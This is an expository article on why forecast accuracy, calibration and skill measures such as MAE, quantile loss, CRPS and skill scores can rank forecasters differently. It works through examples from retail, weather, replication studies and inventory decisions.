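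| Forecast every month | MAE | RMSE | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $300 | $548 | $2,000 |
| $300 | $420 | $458 | $1,400 |
| $500 | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |

Each measure ranks a different forecast first. All three intervals contain every outcome, so the interval score equals the width, and the forecast with the largest MAE scores best because its interval is the narrowest. But spending can't be negative, and if the forecasters cut their intervals off at zero, all three would run from $0 to $1,000 and tie.

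### The same protocol on supermarket sales

Islam and Mohammed then ran their protocol on M5, a public dataset of Walmart sales for 30,490 item-store pairs. With seven simple methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and interval quality was 0.89. It was lowest for intermittent items, at 0.68. This is the same pattern as among the customers, but much weaker.

The researchers first suspected that the marketplace rankings disagreed because they mixed very different types of method. To test this, they added five time-series foundation models, large models trained on many series so they can forecast new ones without further fitting. The correlation stayed at 0.89, and the researchers say they have not found the cause of the difference. The remaining possible causes are the data and the list of methods, which for the marketplace included models trained on the customers' own histories.

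Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A rough 95% range for the twelve-method figure is 0.65 to 0.97, which barely overlaps the marketplace range, although both ranges are too narrow because related methods aren't independent. The similar accuracy of many marketplace methods may have contributed, but nobody has tested this. Fifteen of the 25 had errors within 9% of the lowest, so small differences in interval quality could move a method many places.

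The intervals failed on irregular series in M5 too. The simple baseline's 95% intervals contained the outcome 86% of the time for smooth items, 79% for intermittent ones and 68% for lumpy ones.

Accuracy rankings also depend on whether the forecast is for a total or for its parts. Field Nation's own method takes last year's figure for the same month and adjusts it for recent growth. Among 19 methods tested on the same dates, it ranked second at forecasting the whole marketplace's spending but 17th at forecasting individual customers' spending. On M5, a similar method ranked first of seven on total sales and last on single items. Adding customers together cancels most of their swings. In a typical month, the marketplace total moves by 7% of its average level and the median customer by 32%, so almost any method can forecast the total.

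### Scores that contain accuracy

Many comparisons measure uncertainty with the quantile loss, an approximation to the CRPS for forecasts that consist of a few percentage points of the distribution. Let $\hat y^q$ be the value that the forecaster expects the outcome to fall below with probability $q$. The loss is

$$2q\,(y-\hat y^q)\ \text{if } y>\hat y^q,\qquad 2(1-q)\,(\hat y^q-y)\ \text{otherwise},$$

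added up over the values of $q$. At $q=0.5$ this is the absolute error of the median. If a calibrated bell-curve forecaster reports its 10%, 50% and 90% points, the median supplies 53% of its total loss. A ranking by quantile loss therefore agrees with a ranking by MAE partly by construction.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used those three points in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They showed forecasters the first 20% of a machine-learning training run and asked them to predict the rest of its curve. Their benchmark, Tea Leaves, contains 682 real runs, and they tested 11 language models against 8 other forecasters. To check whether the choice of measure changed the ranking, they compared the order under MAE with the order under five other measures in ten comparisons.

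They reported agreement as Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of methods that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ was 0.97 for RMSE, 0.90 for error relative to a forecast that repeats the last value, and 0.89 for absolute error at the end of the run. For quantile loss it was 0.68, so the two measures agreed on about 84% of pairs. The lowest value for quantile loss was 0.26, or agreement on 63% of pairs, on a set of fine-tuning runs. The quantile-loss figures cover only the 12 or 13 methods that produced quantiles, while the other measures cover 26.

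Kendall's $\tau$ is usually smaller than Spearman's correlation for the same degree of agreement. If the scores followed a bell curve, a $\tau$ of 0.68 would correspond to a Spearman correlation of about 0.86, close to the M5 figure, and a $\tau$ of 0.26 to about 0.38, close to the marketplace figure.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, also found close agreement. They tested 13 methods on data published after 1 January 2026, so that none of the pretrained models could have seen it. Eleven of the methods gave quantiles, and on daily Wikipedia page views those eleven rank in the same order by average quantile loss as by scaled MAE. On Danish electricity the correlation between the two rankings is 0.82, the lowest of the six groups of series where the published averages differ enough to rank the methods. There the Theta method, a classical statistical technique,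 had the smallest error. Google's TimesFM 3 had an 11% larger error but the best quantile loss, by about 1%.

In the M4 competition of 2018, which covered 100,000 series, Slawek Smyl's combination of exponential smoothing and a neural network came first on both point forecasts and 95% intervals, and another team came second on both. Two scores for the whole distribution can also disagree, as the log score and the CRPS did when ranking Covid-19 forecasting teams.

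Quantile loss doesn't always follow accuracy. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared five foundation models with two older methods on six datasets. Ranking the seven methods on the published averages gives correlations between scaled MAE and quantile loss that range from 0.41 on daily crime reports in New York to 1 on monthly patent counts. On the crime data each measure picks a different winner:

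| Method | Scaled MAE | Calibration error | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex (foundation model) | **0.740** | 0.021 | 39.4 |
| YingLong (foundation model) | 0.761 | **0.014** | 40.4 |
| N-BEATS (neural network trained on this data) | 0.767 | 0.103 | **37.8** |

The calibration error is the PIT version of the calibration area, averaged over nine probabilities from 10% to 90%. N-BEATS had the best quantile loss even though it was less accurate and much less well calibrated than TiRex. This may be partly because scaled MAE divides each series' error by its typical day-to-day change, while quantile loss divides by the total of the outcomes.

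Adler and colleagues criticise earlier studies that used quantile loss as evidence of calibration. On blood-glucose data, ARIMA, a classical statistical method, had the lowest quantile loss, 56.3 against 56.6 for TiRex, but its calibration error was 0.141 against 0.031. Quantile loss depends on accuracy and sharpness as well as calibration, so it isn't wrong here, but it can't be used to check calibration.

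### Equal accuracy, different intervals

Pure calibration measures can distinguish between forecasters that are equally accurate. Adler and colleagues tested their methods on random noise, where the best possible forecast is the same bell curve every time. ARIMA and the five foundation models had almost identical scaled errors, between 0.704 and 0.709. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.004 for TimesFM to 0.122 for ARIMA, whose intervals were twice the correct width. A bell curve with double the correct spread would score 0.11, so the excess width accounts for most of ARIMA's calibration error. By the break-even formula, doubling the spread would raise the CRPS by 16%.

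Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a similar result for exchange rates. On 29 currencies, their accuracy test detected no difference between any of the 13 methods, including one that just repeats an earlier value. But the 80% intervals contained the outcome 55% of the time for N-BEATS and 88% of the time for two classical methods.

On average across the seven groups of series, the pretrained models' 80% intervals were too narrow and the classical methods' were too wide. Coverage averaged 71% for Salesforce's Moirai 2 and 89% for Theta. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say this pattern holds in every domain, but their figures include exceptions. For example, an automatic version of ARIMA, a classical method, covered only 72% of outcomes on weather data and 74% on electricity.

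A forecaster can also have both poor accuracy and poor coverage. In Tea Leaves, when language models forecast the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's central forecasts were less accurate than repeating the last value, and its 80% intervals contained 69% of outcomes. GPT-5.6 Sol had positive skill, and its intervals contained 85%. Gemini tended to forecast continued improvement, and its upward bias grew towards the end of the run. This bias both worsens the MAE and leaves more outcomes outside the intervals.

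*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked language models for distributions over 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a given blood mercury level. It divided each model's MAE and CRPS by those of an estimate calculated from five randomly chosen records, so a ratio below 1 means the model did better.

On MAE, most of the models were hard to tell apart and no better than five records. The CRPS separated them more clearly on some subjects:

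| Model | CRPS ratio, company finance | CRPS ratio, health | CRPS ratio, salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |

Renda and colleagues present the CRPS as their measure of calibration, but accuracy affects it as well. Llama 3 8B, which they left out of the accuracy comparison because it misread units, had a CRPS ratio of 19 on health. On finance, the ratios are all close to 1 even though the best models were poorly calibrated. Their intervals had to extend about three stated standard deviations either side of the centre to capture 80% of the true values, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated bell curve.

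### Forecasting the results of repeated experiments

When many laboratories plan to repeat a published experiment, the best forecast usually comes from a meta-analysis, an average of earlier studies. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, compared four such forecasts. One used the plain average of past results, and another adjusted it for features of each study, such as the age of the infants tested. The other two added a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than null ones.

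They first simulated 81 scenarios that varied the amount of publication bias, the variation between studies and the importance of the study features. In 27 scenarios there was no publication bias, so correcting for it made no difference. When the corrected and uncorrected versions are counted together, the forecasts that used study features had the lowest MAE in 50 of the 81 scenarios, while the plain averages had 95% intervals with coverage closest to 95% in 56. The uncorrected forecast with study features had the narrowest intervals in 55 scenarios but the best coverage in only 7, so its intervals were usually too narrow in those 55 scenarios.

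Li and colleagues then forecast the results of two real projects with infants. The first author had not seen these results beforehand. ManyBabies 1 tested whether infants prefer the speech style adults use with babies and supplied 104 estimates. ManyBabies 4 tested whether infants prefer characters who help others, at 33 sites. Errors and widths are in standard deviations of the measured behaviour.

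| Forecast | MAE, ManyBabies 1 | Coverage | Average width | MAE, ManyBabies 4 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.42 | 100% | 2.71 | 0.82 | 84.8% |
| With study features | 0.61 | 88.5% | 2.65 | 0.79 | 84.8% |
| Plain average, corrected for bias | 0.28 | 99.0% | 2.32 | 0.81 | 84.8% |
| With study features, corrected for bias | 0.49 | 95.2% | 2.15 | 0.79 | 87.9% |

In ManyBabies 1, the corrected average was the most accurate forecast, and the corrected forecast with study features had almost perfect coverage. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but the interval widths suggest that the corrected average's intervals were simply too wide. Its RMSE was 0.37, and normally distributed errors of that size need a 95% interval about 1.45 wide. Its intervals were 60% wider than that. The forecast with study features had an RMSE of 0.58,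 which needs a width of 2.27, close to its actual 2.15. Its coverage was therefore right largely because its errors were large enough to match its wide intervals. Narrowing the corrected average's intervals would probably have given the best forecast on both measures.

The samples are also small. In ManyBabies 1, the two coverage figures differ by four estimates out of 104. In ManyBabies 4, the corrected forecast with study features had both the lowest RMSE and the best coverage, so the two measures agreed on the best forecast, but it covered only one more site than the next best. The intervals of all four ManyBabies 4 forecasts missed too many outcomes. The sites followed one shared protocol, so the recorded features hardly varied and could not explain the variation in results.

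Coverage is also easy to raise by widening the intervals. Li and colleagues tried a standard formula instead of their own method for building intervals. In ManyBabies 4, the corrected forecast with study features then had 100% coverage, but its intervals averaged 9.63 wide, which makes them nearly useless for planning a study.

### When to expect disagreement

Irregular series produce disagreement because methods with similar average errors can differ greatly in their large errors. Suppose one method's errors follow a bell curve and another's follow a Laplace distribution, which has more tiny errors and more very large ones. If each method has ideal 95% intervals for its own errors, the two tie on the interval score when the bell-curve method's MAE is 36% larger, or its RMSE 21% larger. Most of the marketplace methods were closer in accuracy than this, within 9% of the best.

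Skewed outcomes can change the coverage ranking without changing the accuracy ranking. Li and colleagues ran their simulation twice, once with bell-curve effects and once with skewed effects, where a few were large and many were small. The corrected forecast with study features most often had the lowest MAE in both. With the standard formula for intervals, the corrected plain average most often had the best coverage under bell-curve effects, while the uncorrected forecast with study features did under skewed effects.

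The rankings are also likely to disagree when models produce their uncertainty in different ways. Adler and colleagues isolated this effect by keeping the foundation models fixed and replacing only the final layer, which turns a model's internal calculations into a distribution. They trained versions that output a bell curve, a Student's $t$ distribution, a mixture of distributions, or a set of quantiles. All four had very similar accuracy, but the bell-curve versions were consistently underconfident and usually had the largest calibration error. The other three were about equally well calibrated.

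## When is a gain in skill, or a loss of accuracy, produced by the measurement?

On New York crime data, N-BEATS had a better quantile loss than TiRex but a larger error, perhaps partly because the two measures are scaled differently. Such scoring choices can make one model look less accurate but more skilful than another when neither has more information about the outcome. Most of these effects have a predictable size, so a reader can check whether a published gap needs another explanation.

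### Reporting the wrong central value

The median of a distribution has the lowest expected absolute error, and the mean has the lowest expected squared error. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) describes such pairings with the term "consistent", taken from Gneiting (2011). A score is consistent for the mean, for example, if forecasters who believe a distribution expect their best score from reporting its mean.

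The choice of central value matters a lot when the distribution is skewed. Suppose the logarithm of an outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The outcome is then lognormal, usually small and occasionally very large, with a median of 1.00 and a mean of 1.65. The table shows what happens when forecasters all issue this correct distribution but report different central values. The last column is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each miss by the outcome.

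| Central value | CRPS | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 1.65 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 2.16 | 197% |
| Median, 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.13 | 2.26 | 113% |
| 0.37 | 0.86 | 1.32 | 2.51 | 68% |

The forecaster who reports the mean has an MAE 12% higher than the one who reports the median, although their forecast distributions are identical. The gap grows with skew, from under 1% when the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.25 to 43% when it is 2.

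Reporting the mean when forecasts are scored by MAE can hide a real improvement. Suppose a better, newer model reports its mean and an older model reports its median, and both issue calibrated lognormal distributions. The older model's log-scale spread could be 19% larger, and its CRPS 15% worse, before its MAE rose to that of the newer model. Below that point, the newer model would show higher skill but lower accuracy, and the loss of accuracy would disappear if it reported its median.

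The training loss can determine which value a model reports. *Deterministic Prediction as Global Velocity* (2026) describes a forecaster in which one part supplies a single-valued baseline and another refines a distribution around it. Training the baseline on absolute error worked better overall than training it on squared error, as measured by a version of the CRPS for totals across several series, and it better preserved the skewness of skewed data. Training on absolute error also centres the baseline on the median, so a comparison by MAE favours models trained this way over models trained on squared error, even if both have learned equally well.

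The remedy is to choose the central value of each forecaster's distribution that suits the measure. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark that scores forecasting models on data that didn't exist when they made their forecasts, using the mean for RMSE and the median for MAPE. But the median is the wrong choice for MAPE. Dividing by the outcome gives small outcomes more weight, so the best value is below the median, at 0.37 in the example.

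### Comparing a distribution with a single value

The CRPS of a single-valued forecast equals its absolute error, so researchers can compare single-valued and probabilistic forecasts on the same scale. Forecaster A's errors at the weather station have a standard deviation of 1.0 °C. If A states no uncertainty, its CRPS is its MAE, 0.798 °C. If A adds the correct spread around the same central forecasts, its CRPS falls to 0.564 °C. This gives a skill score of 0.29 relative to the single-valued version, even though the central forecasts are no more accurate.

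The 29% gain is for normal distributions. Adding the correct distribution around the median gains 25% for Laplace errors, 24% for the lognormal outcome above, and 50% for the day when a cold front made 16 and 24 °C equally likely. The gain can't exceed 50%, because the expected CRPS of a correct distribution is half the average distance between two draws, and that distance is at least the average distance from a draw to the median, which is the MAE.

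Several recent papers make this comparison. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen et al.) treats a point forecast as a distribution with all its probability on one value. *RainAtlas* (Lemaire, Schmidt et al., 2026) compares models that turn coarse rainfall data into maps with 2 km detail. It uses MAE to score the one neural network that gives a single map, and CRPS to score the others, which each generate eight possible maps.

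| Region | Single map, MAE | Diffusion model, CRPS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.575 | 0.459 | 20% |
| Europe | 0.295 | 0.244 | 17% |
| East Asia | 1.079 | 0.883 | 18% |

Gaps of this size could come entirely from forecasting a distribution instead of a single map, so the column that combines MAE and CRPS can't show that the diffusion model locates rain better. Lemaire and colleagues have other evidence for the diffusion model, since the single maps were too smooth and did poorly on rain above 5 mm an hour.

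*Exploring Convolutional Neural Processes for Weather Downscaling* (Passos, 2026), a student project at ETH Zürich, gives enough numbers to separate the two effects. Passos trained a network to estimate daily maximum temperatures across Switzerland on a 1 km grid. The network's skill score was 0.524 against simple interpolation of a coarser grid. The interpolation gives single values, so Passos used its MAE as its CRPS. That MAE must have been about 2.54 °C, which allows two other comparisons.

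| Comparison | Network (°C) | Interpolation (°C) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's CRPS against interpolation's MAE | 1.21 | 2.54 | 0.52 |
| MAE against MAE | 1.31 | 2.54 | 0.48 |
| CRPS against CRPS, if the interpolation had the correct bell-curve spread | 1.21 | 1.80 | 0.33 |

Most of the published skill comes from the network's better central forecasts. Its stated spread contributed little because it was far too narrow, with 90% intervals that contained the outcome at most 20% of the time. If a user had given the interpolation a sensible spread based on its past errors, the network's advantage would have been much smaller.

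Comparing a distribution with a single value is valid, because the CRPS is proper and someone who treats a single forecast as certain really is worse off for it. The comparison measures the benefit of switching from a single number to a distribution. It doesn't show that the new model has more information, or that it beats the old one with a simple estimate of uncertainty attached. To test that, Biegert and colleagues first convert single-valued forecasts into distributions with EasyUQ, the isotonic fit behind the potential CRPS.

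### Ensembles of different sizes

Researchers usually estimate the CRPS of an ensemble with members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ by

$$\frac1M\sum_{m}|x_m-y|-\frac1{2M^2}\sum_{m}\sum_{n}|x_m-x_n| .$$

The second term is the credit for spread, and it is too small on average. Of the $M^2$ pairs, $M$ pair a member with itself and contribute a distance of zero. Let $\Delta$ be the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast distribution. If the outcome behaves like another draw, the first term averages $\Delta$ and the second averages $\tfrac12\Delta(1-1/M)$. The estimate therefore averages

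$$\tfrac12\Delta\Big(1+\frac1M\Big),$$

while the distribution's true expected CRPS is $\tfrac12\Delta$. The inflation is 25% for four members, 12.5% for eight, 2% for 50 and 1% for 90. Someone who drew four members and then 90 from the same perfect distribution would find a skill score of 0.19 for the larger ensemble.

Ferro's "fair" CRPS divides the double sum by $2M(M-1)$ instead of $2M^2$. This no longer counts the pairs of a member with itself, so the inflation disappears on average. For the earlier ensemble of 18, 20 and 22 °C with an outcome of 21 °C, the credit rises from 0.89 to 1.33 °C and the score falls from 0.78 to 0.33 °C. *RainAtlas* uses the fair version. With the ordinary version, the eight-member diffusion model's CRPS for the United States would have been about 12% higher, and its lead over the single map would have shrunk from 20% to about 10%.

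In *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting*, Fahad and Singh (2026) used a neural network to turn four-member forecasts from a US physics-based model into 90-member forecasts of weekly rain and temperature up to four weeks ahead. On data from 2021 to 2025, they scored the network against the physics-based model twice, first with four members each and then with all 90 of the network's members.

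| Quantity | CRPS skill, 4 against 4 | CRPS skill, 90 against 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 22.0% | 32.2% |
| Temperature | 25.6% | 34.0% |

The network is the same in both columns. The RMSE skill of its ensemble mean also improved by five to seven points, because averaging 90 members leaves less noise than averaging four.

As Fahad and Singh point out, the ordinary estimate isn't fully fair even between ensembles of equal size. The inflation is $\Delta/2M$, where $\Delta$ depends on the ensemble's spread, so it is smaller for a narrow ensemble. At the weather station, this hid most of the loss from halving the spread of a nine-member ensemble. With four members it reverses the ranking. The narrow ensemble's true CRPS is 8% worse than that of an ensemble with the correct spread, but its ordinary estimate is 3.5% better. Developers who use the ordinary formula to choose between small ensembles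 may therefore prefer an overconfident one.

*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses the fair CRPS because its average doesn't depend on ensemble size. It keeps the ordinary RMSE of the ensemble mean and accepts a small bias from unequal ensemble sizes. The ordinary CRPS is still useful because it includes the benefit of having more members. For example, a person who estimates the chance of frost by counting members is better off with 90 than with four. The fair score compares the distributions behind the ensembles, as if each model had unlimited members.

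### Choosing the reference

Forecaster B's CRPS is 0.622 °C whatever the reference, but its skill score depends on the reference. The score is 0.45 against climatology, 0.06 against A, and 0.61 against the long-run average temperature stated as a single value.

An outdated climatology also raises skill. If the weather station has warmed by 1 °C since the reference period, the old climatology is 1 °C too cold and its CRPS rises from 1.13 to 1.27 °C. B's skill then rises from 0.45 to 0.51, although its forecasts haven't changed. A climatology based on a small sample has a similar effect. If it is made from the temperatures of 20 past years, it is a 20-member ensemble, and the ordinary formula inflates its CRPS by 5%. Even a forecaster who issued the true long-run distribution would appear to have a skill of about 0.05.

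Fahad and Singh used a fixed climatology computed from 1999 to 2019 observations, after rejecting an earlier version based on four evaluation years as too noisy. They also found that subtracting the physics-based model's average error gave a sizeable part of the network's improvement on temperature. A bias-corrected reference would therefore have made the network look less skilful.

When two models are scored against the same reference on the same cases, changing that reference can't alter which model has the better average score. Different papers rarely use the same reference for their skill scores, so the safest check is to compare the raw scores.

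### Averaging ratios

Evaluations often cover many series with different scales, and the measured skill can depend on how researchers combine the results. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two machine-learning training runs from their benchmark, Tea Leaves. A baseline that repeats the last observed value has an MAE of 0.20 on both runs. A forecaster has an MAE of 0.05 on the first and 0.30 on the second, so its error ratios are 0.25 and 1.5. The geometric mean of the ratios is 0.61, which gives a skill of 39%. Summing the errors instead gives 0.35 for the forecaster and 0.40 for the baseline, which is a skill of 12.5%.

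Zhao and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that a run with large losses can't dominate the result. It also lets a halved error on one run cancel a doubled error on another, so skill no longer follows the average error. Suppose a second forecaster has an MAE of 0.15 on both runs. Its average error is lower than the first forecaster's (0.15 against 0.175), but its skill is also lower (25% against 39%). Neither forecaster states any uncertainty, so the averaging alone gives the first one higher skill with lower accuracy.

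The plain average of error ratios can give a different skill from both the summed errors and the geometric mean of the ratios. Suppose a forecaster misses by 0.3 °C at a calm station where the reference misses by 0.2 °C, and by 1 °C at a stormy station where the reference misses by 2 °C. Skill is 41% from the summed errors, 13% from the geometric mean of the ratios, and zero from their plain average. The summed errors mostly reflect the stormy station, while both averages of the ratios weight the stations equally.

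Error ratios also cause problems when either error is near zero. A perfect forecast of one run would make the geometric mean zero and the skill 100%, however bad the other forecasts were. If the reference is perfect, the ratio is undefined. The reference was perfect in 17 of 150 reinforcement-learning runs in Tea Leaves, and Zhao and colleagues excluded those runs for every method. If two ways of averaging give different rankings, readers need the results for each series to see which series caused the difference.

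### Wheatcroft's case against skill scores

In *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, Wheatcroft (2019) argues that researchers should often abandon the ratio. He first objects that a skill score measures progress towards a perfect forecast, which nobody can make. Weather observations contain errors, so even a perfect model would give a distribution. A skill of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of the possible improvement remains. In the simulation by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, the ideal forecaster's skill was only 0.28.

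The second objection is statistical. Take two equally good forecasters whose errors are independent draws from the same bell curve, and compare their mean squared errors over $N$ cases. The expected skill score of either against the other is

$$1-\frac{N}{N-2},$$

which is −0.25 for 10 cases, −0.07 for 30 and −0.02 for 100. An unusually low error for the reference lowers the skill score by more than an equally unusual high error raises it. Wheatcroft found a similar bias in simulations with the Brier score and the log score.

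His third objection is that the ratio can make a score lose its meaning. The difference between two log scores has a direct interpretation. B's average log score at the weather station is 3.75 lower than A's, so B typically gives the outcome about 42 times as much probability density as A. Dividing by a reference score removes this interpretation. For a continuous outcome, the log score of a perfect forecast is also infinite, which makes the log skill score useless. Wheatcroft recommends reporting the plain difference between average scores, which has no such bias.

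Pohle and colleagues don't respond to Wheatcroft directly, but their defence of skill scores answers some of these objections. They interpret the score as a percentage reduction in loss relative to a benchmark, which makes sense even if a perfect forecast is unattainable. A 10% improvement might justify adopting a new method where a 1% improvement would not, while a raw difference is hard to judge without knowing the scale. They agree with Wheatcroft about the log score and exclude it from their skill scores.

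The bias also matters less in most practical comparisons, because it shrinks as the number of cases grows and when the forecasters make similar mistakes. If the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.9, it falls to about a fifth of the size above. Wheatcroft accepts that a skill score based on MAE is easy to understand, since 0.25 means that the average miss is 25% smaller. The CRPS is also in the outcome's units, so a similar defence applies to it. Reporting the difference in degrees beside the percentage adds only one column and addresses most of the complaint.

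### Differences due to chance

With a finite number of days, one of two equally good forecasters will always have the better average. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test, from 1995. For each day $t$, subtract one forecaster's score from the other's to get $d_t$, then average the differences over $N$ days to get $\bar d$. The test statistic is

$$\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/N}},$$

where $\hat V$ is an estimate of the variance of the differences that also counts the correlation between nearby days. If the forecasters are equally good, the statistic approximately follows a standard bell curve, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The test works for absolute errors, the CRPS or the log score, because it needs only the daily differences.

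B's CRPS is 0.042 °C lower than A's. Suppose the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. If the days were independent, about 350 of them would bring the expected test statistic to 1.96. But weather persists. If the correlation between neighbouring days' differences were 0.5 and halved with each further day, the variance of the average would triple, and the expected statistic would take nearly three years to reach 1.96. Ignoring the correlation would make too many differences appear significant.

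Most papers compare many variables and lead times, which also raises the chance of a false positive. If two models are equally good at 20 independent tasks, the chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level is 64%. Pohle and colleagues address this with confidence bands that cover a whole set of skill scores at once. They resample blocks of consecutive days, keeping all the scores from a day together, and recalculate every skill score each time to estimate how much it varies by chance. They then widen all the intervals by a common factor.

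One version, the sup-t band, sets this factor from the largest standardised deviation across all the scores in each resample. The other uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. At 90% confidence, the Bonferroni interval extends 1.64 standard errors on either side for a single score, 2.81 for 20 scores and only 3.89 for 1,000. Pohle and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni version for time series because its extra width partly compensates for variance estimates that tend to be too low when days are correlated.

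They applied the bands to forecasts of US economic growth, inflation and interest rates, comparing a model whose parameters change over time with one whose parameters are fixed. On average, the model with changing parameters improved the mean forecasts by about 1.8% and the full distributions by about 6.2%. These percentages come from different scores, so they aren't directly comparable, and the uncertainty was much higher for the mean forecasts. For the distributions, the improvement was about 15% one quarter ahead, then declined, and was significant only up to the third quarter.

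EasyUQ turned Pangu-Weather's single temperature forecasts for Europe in 2022 into distributions. These were significantly better than ECMWF's ensemble up to about 100 hours ahead, but the ensemble was more accurate beyond 150 hours.

The test and the bands take the forecasts as fixed. They can show that one set of forecasts is better than another, but a neural network retrained from a different random start would issue different forecasts. Fahad and Singh trained five copies of each of four versions of their network, and the 95% intervals across copies ranged from ±1.3 to ±4.7 points of skill. Resampling the forecast dates for a single copy gave 90% intervals of about ±1.5 points at most.

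The copy they used for their main results differed from the average of its five retrained counterparts by more than those intervals suggest. Its temperature skill was 34.0% against an average of 43.2%, and its rain skill was 32.2% against 28.4%. Some of the design changes they tested had effects far larger than this variation. Two changes to how the network generates its ensemble together raised rain skill from 14.1% to 28.4%. But one of them alone, a learned adjustment of the spread, raised temperature skill only from 36.3% to 38.1%, well within the variation between copies.

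*RainAtlas* shows the same problem in a comparison between models. Lemaire and colleagues planned three training runs per model but had completed only one or two for a few of them. In East Asia, the average CRPS was 0.929 for a two-stage diffusion model and 0.883 for the ordinary diffusion model. The standard deviation across the two-stage model's runs was 0.102, more than twice the gap, so comparing a single run of each could easily have reversed their order.

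## Which measure should decide when a forecast guides a decision?

A comparison with no measurement faults can still pick the wrong forecaster for a particular user, because different decisions use different parts of a forecast. Someone choosing a coat needs only the central value of a temperature forecast, but someone deciding how much stock to hold may need a value well above the center of a demand forecast, and that value depends on the stated spread.

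### The best order is a percentile

Suppose a café orders milk each evening for the next day. Every litre it runs short costs $0.90 in lost sales, and every litre left over costs $0.10. Forecasters A and B now predict its demand in litres, with the same errors and stated spreads they had in degrees (1.0 and 0.3 for A, 1.1 and 1.0 for B).

Write $b$ for the cost of a litre short, $h$ for the cost of a litre left over, and $F(q)$ for the probability that demand is at or below the order $q$. Ordering a little more saves $b$ per extra litre if demand exceeds $q$, and wastes $h$ per extra litre if it doesn't. The café should therefore raise its order until the two balance:

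$$b\,\big(1-F(q)\big)=h\,F(q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad F(q)=\frac{b}{b+h}.$$

Here the ratio is 0.9, so the best order is the 90th percentile of the predictive distribution. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

A's 90th percentile is only 0.38 litres above its central forecast, so a café that stocks to that percentile runs out on 35% of days instead of the intended 10%. B's 90th percentile is 1.28 litres above its central forecast, and a café that stocks to it runs out on 12% of days. The average daily cost is $0.274 with A and $0.194 with B, so using B costs 29% less even though its forecasts are less accurate.

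If a shortage and a surplus each cost $0.50 a litre, the best order is the median. The average cost is then half the MAE, and A's is lower, at $0.399 against $0.439. The table varies the two costs while keeping their sum at $1 a litre.

| Cost of a litre short | Best percentile | Daily cost with A | Daily cost with B | Daily cost with A after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 50th | $0.399 | $0.439 | $0.399 |
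| $0.73 | 73rd | $0.363 | $0.364 | $0.331 |
| $0.90 | 90th | $0.274 | $0.194 | $0.175 |
| $0.99 | 99th | $0.150 | $0.030 | $0.027 |

A is preferable between about the 27th and 73rd percentiles, where its smaller errors matter more than its overconfidence. Outside that range its overconfidence matters more, so the other forecast is preferable. A shortage costs about 2.7 times as much as a surplus at the 73rd percentile, and the ratio is reversed at the 27th.

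Recalibrating both forecasters removes the conflict. A calibrated forecaster whose errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ has an average cost of $s\,\varphi(z)$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the median and the chosen percentile. This cost is proportional to $s$ at every percentile, so recalibrated A is 9% cheaper than recalibrated B for every café, whatever its costs.

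### What the CRPS assumes about users

The CRPS is twice the average of these costs over all percentiles from 0 to 100. If cafés' best percentiles were spread evenly over that range, A, with a CRPS of 0.664, would cost them an average of $0.332 a day, and B would cost them $0.311.

That makes the CRPS a sensible choice for a weather service or a statistics office, which has many users and doesn't know their costs. But using it assumes that all percentiles matter equally and that $b+h$ is the same for everyone. A leads to lower costs for the middle 46% of percentiles, so if most users fall in that range, the CRPS favors the wrong forecaster for them. For one user with known costs, the average cost at that user's percentile is a better guide.

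### Paying for protection

Many decisions are choices between acting and not acting. In the cost–loss model, protection costs $C$, and an unprotected user loses $L$ if the event happens. If the chance of the event is $p$, going without protection costs $pL$ on average, so the user should pay for protection when $p$ exceeds $C/L$.

The earlier rain forecaster shows how much that ratio matters. Rain fell on two of its ten 10% days and six of its ten 90% days, so recalibration changes the 10% forecasts to 20% and the 90% forecasts to 60%. Suppose a builder loses $1,000 whenever rain falls on an uncovered site. The table gives the builder's total expense over the 20 days.

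| Cost of covering the site | Original forecasts | 40% every day | Recalibrated forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $150 | $3,500 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| $300 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| $500 | $7,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| $700 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

The original forecasts save money when covering the site costs between $200 and $600, even though their Brier score is worse than the constant forecast's. They lose money when covering it costs between $100 and $200 or between $600 and $900, because the builder acts on probabilities that are too extreme. The recalibrated forecasts never cost more than either alternative.

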